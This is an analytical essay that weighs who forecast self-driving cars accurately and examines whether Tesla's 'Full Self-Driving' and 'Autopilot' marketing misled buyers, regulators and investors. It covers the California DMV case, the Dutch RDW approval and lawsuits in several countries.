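When a famous forecast date arrives, people remember the forecasts that failed loudly. Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* recalls that five years earlier virtually every major carmaker and technology company had predicted widespread deployment by 2020. The dated announcements were more mixed. Toyota promised only highway driving, and Ford's date was 2021. Honda's modest forecast, which missed by a few months, is hardly ever mentioned, though Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* credits it. In 2017 Honda expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it launched one in March 2021.

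Sceptics have the opposite problem. The famous ones are well known partly because the cars were late, and plenty of others said much the same. In a 2014 survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, 30% said that Level 4 vehicles would never be commonplace on British roads, which makes about a thousand anonymous sceptics. If the cars had come quickly, we would remember Brooks as another expert who failed to foresee them, and someone would have praised an optimist from the same survey as far-sighted.

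A fair comparison needs forecasters who were chosen before the results were known. The symposium survey, the online surveys and the tournament meet this condition because their data include everyone who answered, but the lists of executives' announcements and the famous sceptics don't meet it. This is a good reason to trust the surveys' poor results more than any individual's good ones. Brooks is a partial exception, because he committed himself to a full list of predictions in advance and has never removed any.

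### What the evidence supports

On long-range questions before 2020, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done at least as well as anyone in this section. That forecaster would have scored perfectly on the Metaculus question about 2018, the symposium's freeway dates and Christiano's bet. Brooks's successful forecasts also predicted no change, up to a given date, so on the dates that have passed he can only match that forecaster.

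Since then, forecasting "no change" has done badly. It would have missed Waymo's opening in Phoenix in 2020, the two cities added in 2025 and the run of openings in 2026. When a technology arrives late, one would expect this rule to do well for years and then start to fail, but the rule gives no indication of when to stop using it.

No private car that needs no supervision has gone on sale yet, so the forecasts with the latest dates automatically rank best so far. Shladover and Litman are ahead of the people at the 2014 symposium, who are ahead of the executives who named dates around 2020. If such a car goes on sale in 2029, Shladover's forecast of 2075 will be the worst on the list.

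For taxis, the ranking of forecasters is nearly reversed. Underwood's panel expected driverless taxis in 2030, though it meant taxis that could drive on any road, and Brooks expected a convenient city service in 2032 at the earliest. In 2015 Google hoped to have something commercial by 2020, which was much closer than either forecast.

The evidence doesn't show whether crowds beat experts or bettors beat both. The crowds forecast months ahead and the experts years ahead, and the only long-range bets on record are about one subject. The crowds stated probabilities, so a reader can work out how wrong they were. The 217 conference delegates each gave only a year, so nobody can tell which of them were sure of 2020 and which were guessing.

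## When is a self-driving claim misleading, whatever happens later?

Judging forecasters by a Brier score assumes that they were trying to be right. Carmakers have other reasons to name an early date, and much of what they tell customers isn't a forecast. Even if every Tesla could drive its owner home unsupervised tomorrow, some of what the company said in 2016 and 2021 would still have been misleading at the time.

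### Four uses of one phrase

Tesla has used "full self-driving" as a description of its cars, a prediction about them, a promise to people who pay for it, and the name of a product.

| Use | Example from Tesla | How it goes wrong | When people can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The system can make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | The car can't do it | At once |
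| Prediction | Complete autonomy in about two years, said in 2015 | The date passes and the thing hasn't happened | On the date |
| Promise to a buyer | A paid package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" | This buyer doesn't get what they paid for | When a reasonable time has run out, or when the seller admits it can't deliver |
| Name | "Autopilot" | People who hear it believe something false about the car | When someone asks them what they think it means |

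Later events can't make a false description true. If a website says in 2021 that a car needs no driver when it does, the arrival of driverless cars in 2028 doesn't make that sentence true, and anyone who believed it and slept at the wheel was in just as much danger. Similarly, other people's cars can't fulfil a promise that someone made about their own.

Some statements belong in two rows. In 2016 Tesla said that all the cars it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. This described the cars, but it could only be true if somebody later wrote software that did all the driving on that hardware. Nobody had yet written such software for any hardware, so Tesla was stating as fact something it couldn't have known.

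A seller can also move from one use to another under criticism, and Tesla did this in California.

### The California case

The California DMV, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, objected to Tesla's marketing from May 2021 onwards, most of it on the company's website. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to the sentence about "no action required". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this marketing and still couldn't in December 2025.

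Tesla first argued that the complaint came too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, had implicitly approved them, and was now violating the company's right to free speech. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. The hearing took place in July 2025, and the DMV adopted the judge's findings in December 2025.

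*FSD false advertising case*, from Electrek, an outlet very critical of Tesla, quotes the judge's decision. Tesla has long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the aircraft system, which still needs a pilot, and the judge did not find the word "unambiguously false". But a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car doesn't need their constant attention, and the judge considered it unlawful to mislead people with an ambiguous word while keeping some deniability. The judge considered "Full Self-Driving" worse, calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

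Tesla replied that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. Its chief executive weakened that defence by telling people every year that the name would soon be literally true. Tesla also said that the "no action required" sentence described its intentions for the future, but the judge rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense.

None of this required proof that anyone at Tesla had lied, because California forbids carmakers to publish statements that they know, or would know if they took reasonable care, to be misleading.

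The judge considered making Tesla pay money back, but the case hadn't established any measurable financial harm, and so proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) confirmed that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and would keep its licences. Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped the Autopilot feature itself across the United States and Canada. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

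It is a little strange that the phrase the judge called plainly false is still in use, with a qualification in brackets, when the word the judge found only ambiguous has been dropped. The qualification contradicts the words before it, but a buyer who reads the whole phrase will at least know that someone has to watch the road.

Tesla is still contesting the finding. Its lawsuit, dated four days before the DMV's all-clear, asks a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which Tesla calls "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's main argument that the DMV has no evidence any Californian was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the software without seeing repeated warnings that the car isn't autonomous. The warnings exist and help Tesla's case,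 but the judge also considered surveys of what people believed after seeing the marketing, and a warning in the manual comes late for someone who chose the car because of its name.

### "Not self-driving", in the regulator's words

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised software for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. RDW states that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving." The driver stays responsible and may not, for example, read a newspaper. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and the system eventually locks out a driver who keeps failing to pay attention.

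RDW therefore approved the product for what it does and contradicted its name in the same announcement. In its June *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) with the software and no "relevant incidents", but it didn't define "relevant". That record also reflects the software together with an attentive driver. RDW warns that the European and American versions are not comparable, so the approval is weak evidence about the cars that Musk's American customers own.

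Tesla has since dropped the name in Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla began calling the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in early October but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site. RDW has approved the new name for the car's display and manual.

The rest of the European Union may decide soon whether to approve Tesla's software. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the meeting expected to consider it has moved to 15 December, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states may vote that day. Germany's transport minister supports a quick approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026), and France will vote in favour, according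 to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the vote passes, it would be misleading to say that Europe has approved full self-driving, because the software is a driver-assistance system whose European name no longer includes the word "self-driving".

### What did the buyers pay for?

A regulator can make a company change its advertising without asking who believed it, but a buyer who wants money back has to show what Tesla told them or what it owed them.

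Tesla owners in California are suing in federal court over the 2016 hardware claim, which they say persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of them sue together, because they had probably all been exposed to the claim on Tesla's website. On 16 October 2026 a three-judge appeals panel reversed her decision because it found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

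The appeals court did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case is still pending. The owners have asked the full appeals court to let them proceed as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court's answer matters a great deal in practice, because few people will hire a lawyer over the price of one software package. Electrek reports that a few owners have won small-claims cases in the United States and Britain.

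On 29 October 2026 a Seoul court rejected a claim by 88 Tesla owners for refunds of the "Full Self-Driving" package. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026), the court held that the package didn't promise driving without human intervention, that Tesla had delivered some of its functions, and that the rest depended on technical progress and regulators. It also found that buyers had known some functions could take a long time. In China, ten owners are suing for refunds and for damages of three times what they paid.

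A judge in California found "Full Self-Driving" unambiguously false, and a court in Seoul found that Tesla hadn't breached its contract by selling a package with that name. The two decisions are compatible because the California judge asked what the words would make a shopper believe, while the Seoul court asked what the contract obliged Tesla to deliver. A name can mislead people even if the seller delivers exactly what the small print describes.

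### Why investors find it hard to sue over a forecast

Shareholders lose money when a forecast pushes up the share price and then fails. In 2023 some Tesla shareholders sued the company and Musk in San Francisco, in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, alleging that they had overstated how well and how safely Tesla's driving software worked. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in September 2024, partly because the law protects forecasts and vague optimism.

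The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies' forecasts from some investor lawsuits. Investors can't sue over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, they have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, so a reckless forecast is still protected. Congress wanted companies to be able to discuss their plans without facing a lawsuit each time a plan failed.

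Courts also reject legal claims based on vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because sensible investors don't rely on it. Puffery can be hard to identify. For example, Musk's July 2020 remark that Tesla was very close to Level 5 combined an exactly defined term, Level 5, with the undefined phrase "very close".

Neither protection covers a false statement about the present, such as "our cars drive themselves." Both give considerable protection to forecasts such as "our cars will drive themselves next year," the kind of statement Musk made most often. A company can therefore win such a case without anyone examining whether the forecasts were honest. The 1995 Act also generally stops shareholders from demanding internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and this one didn't.

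### When a failed forecast is a deception

Anyone who makes a forecast implies that they believe it, and that implication can be false on the day they speak. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 English case, company directors had borrowed money from the public after misstating how they intended to use it. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

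To prove that a failed forecast was a deception, a critic has to show that the speaker didn't believe it, or knew facts against it and withheld them. The US Supreme Court ruled similarly on opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, holding that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that the listener would expect to hear. People who don't care whether their forecast is true are a harder case. The ordinary law of fraud generally treats them as deceivers, but the 1995 Act doesn't.

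Musk's missed dates don't show whether he was lying or incurably optimistic, because one would expect ten missed deadlines in either case. Other evidence is needed to tell the two apart.

#### The case that Musk misled people

The most damaging document is the DMV's notes on a call with Tesla in March 2021, when Musk was publicly forecasting Level 5 by the end of the year. According to the notes, which became public that May, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told DMV officials that Musk's message "does not match engineering reality" and that the cars were at Level 2. The marketing in the DMV's case begins two months after that call. Electrek reports that California found that Tesla was telling the public one thing and the DMV another.

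The 2016 video is the other strong piece of evidence. If Musk knew about the mapped route and the takeovers during test runs, he left out what viewers needed to know when he said "no human input at all", even if that was true of the take Tesla published.

Musk also had a motive to predict early dates, because the software is an important source of income for Tesla and buyers were more willing to pay for self-driving when it seemed a year away. His confidence hardly fell, although each missed date was a reason to lower it.

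#### The case that he believed it

In the same DMV notes, Tesla's staff explained that Musk was extrapolating from how fast the software was improving, and they couldn't say whether that pace would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. This is a defence of Musk, because extrapolating from rapid improvement is a common honest mistake.

Many people with less to gain were also too optimistic, including the 2014 expert panel and Andrej Karpathy before he worked for Tesla.

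Musk also missed most of his other dates, such as those for factories and new models, which looks like a general habit of optimism. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an early date for a new model also helps the share price. His choice of near dates also suggests optimism, since a careful fraudster would prefer a date so far off that nobody would check it. But promising self-driving "next year" sells more cars this year, and for a long time missing those dates did him little harm.

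Tesla's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. That is good evidence that Musk believed the technology would work eventually, but much weaker evidence that in January 2021 he believed it would work by December.

The case for deception is stronger for Tesla's statements about the present than for Musk's dates. He may have been sincere about where the technology was heading but careless about the year, and a buyer deciding whether to pay for the package would have wanted to know that. The best remaining evidence would be Tesla's internal schedules. Musk's public date was a deception if he had seen an engineering plan in early 2021 that put unsupervised driving years away, but not if he was relying on a bad plan that scheduled it for December.

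### Cars that will never get it

For some customers, it no longer matters when the forecast comes true. Tesla has admitted that cars with its Hardware 3 computer can't run unsupervised driving, and many of their owners paid for "Full Self-Driving Capability". One of the remedies Tesla offers them is to move the package to a new car, which means buying another Tesla.

The Seoul court counted a recent update that lets Hardware 3 cars recognise traffic lights and drive in cities as part of what Tesla owed, so it would probably say that such owners have received something. This is a fair point about the contract, and the cars do far more than they did when people bought them. But it doesn't help an owner who paid because Tesla's website said the car already had all the hardware it needed.

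If Tesla meets its current date, the first customers' cars will drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's taxi zones. People could then argue about whether Musk's December 2015 forecast came true nine years late or is still unfulfilled. Someone who bought a Hardware 3 car in 2019 and paid for the package would have waited eight years and would still have to watch the road.
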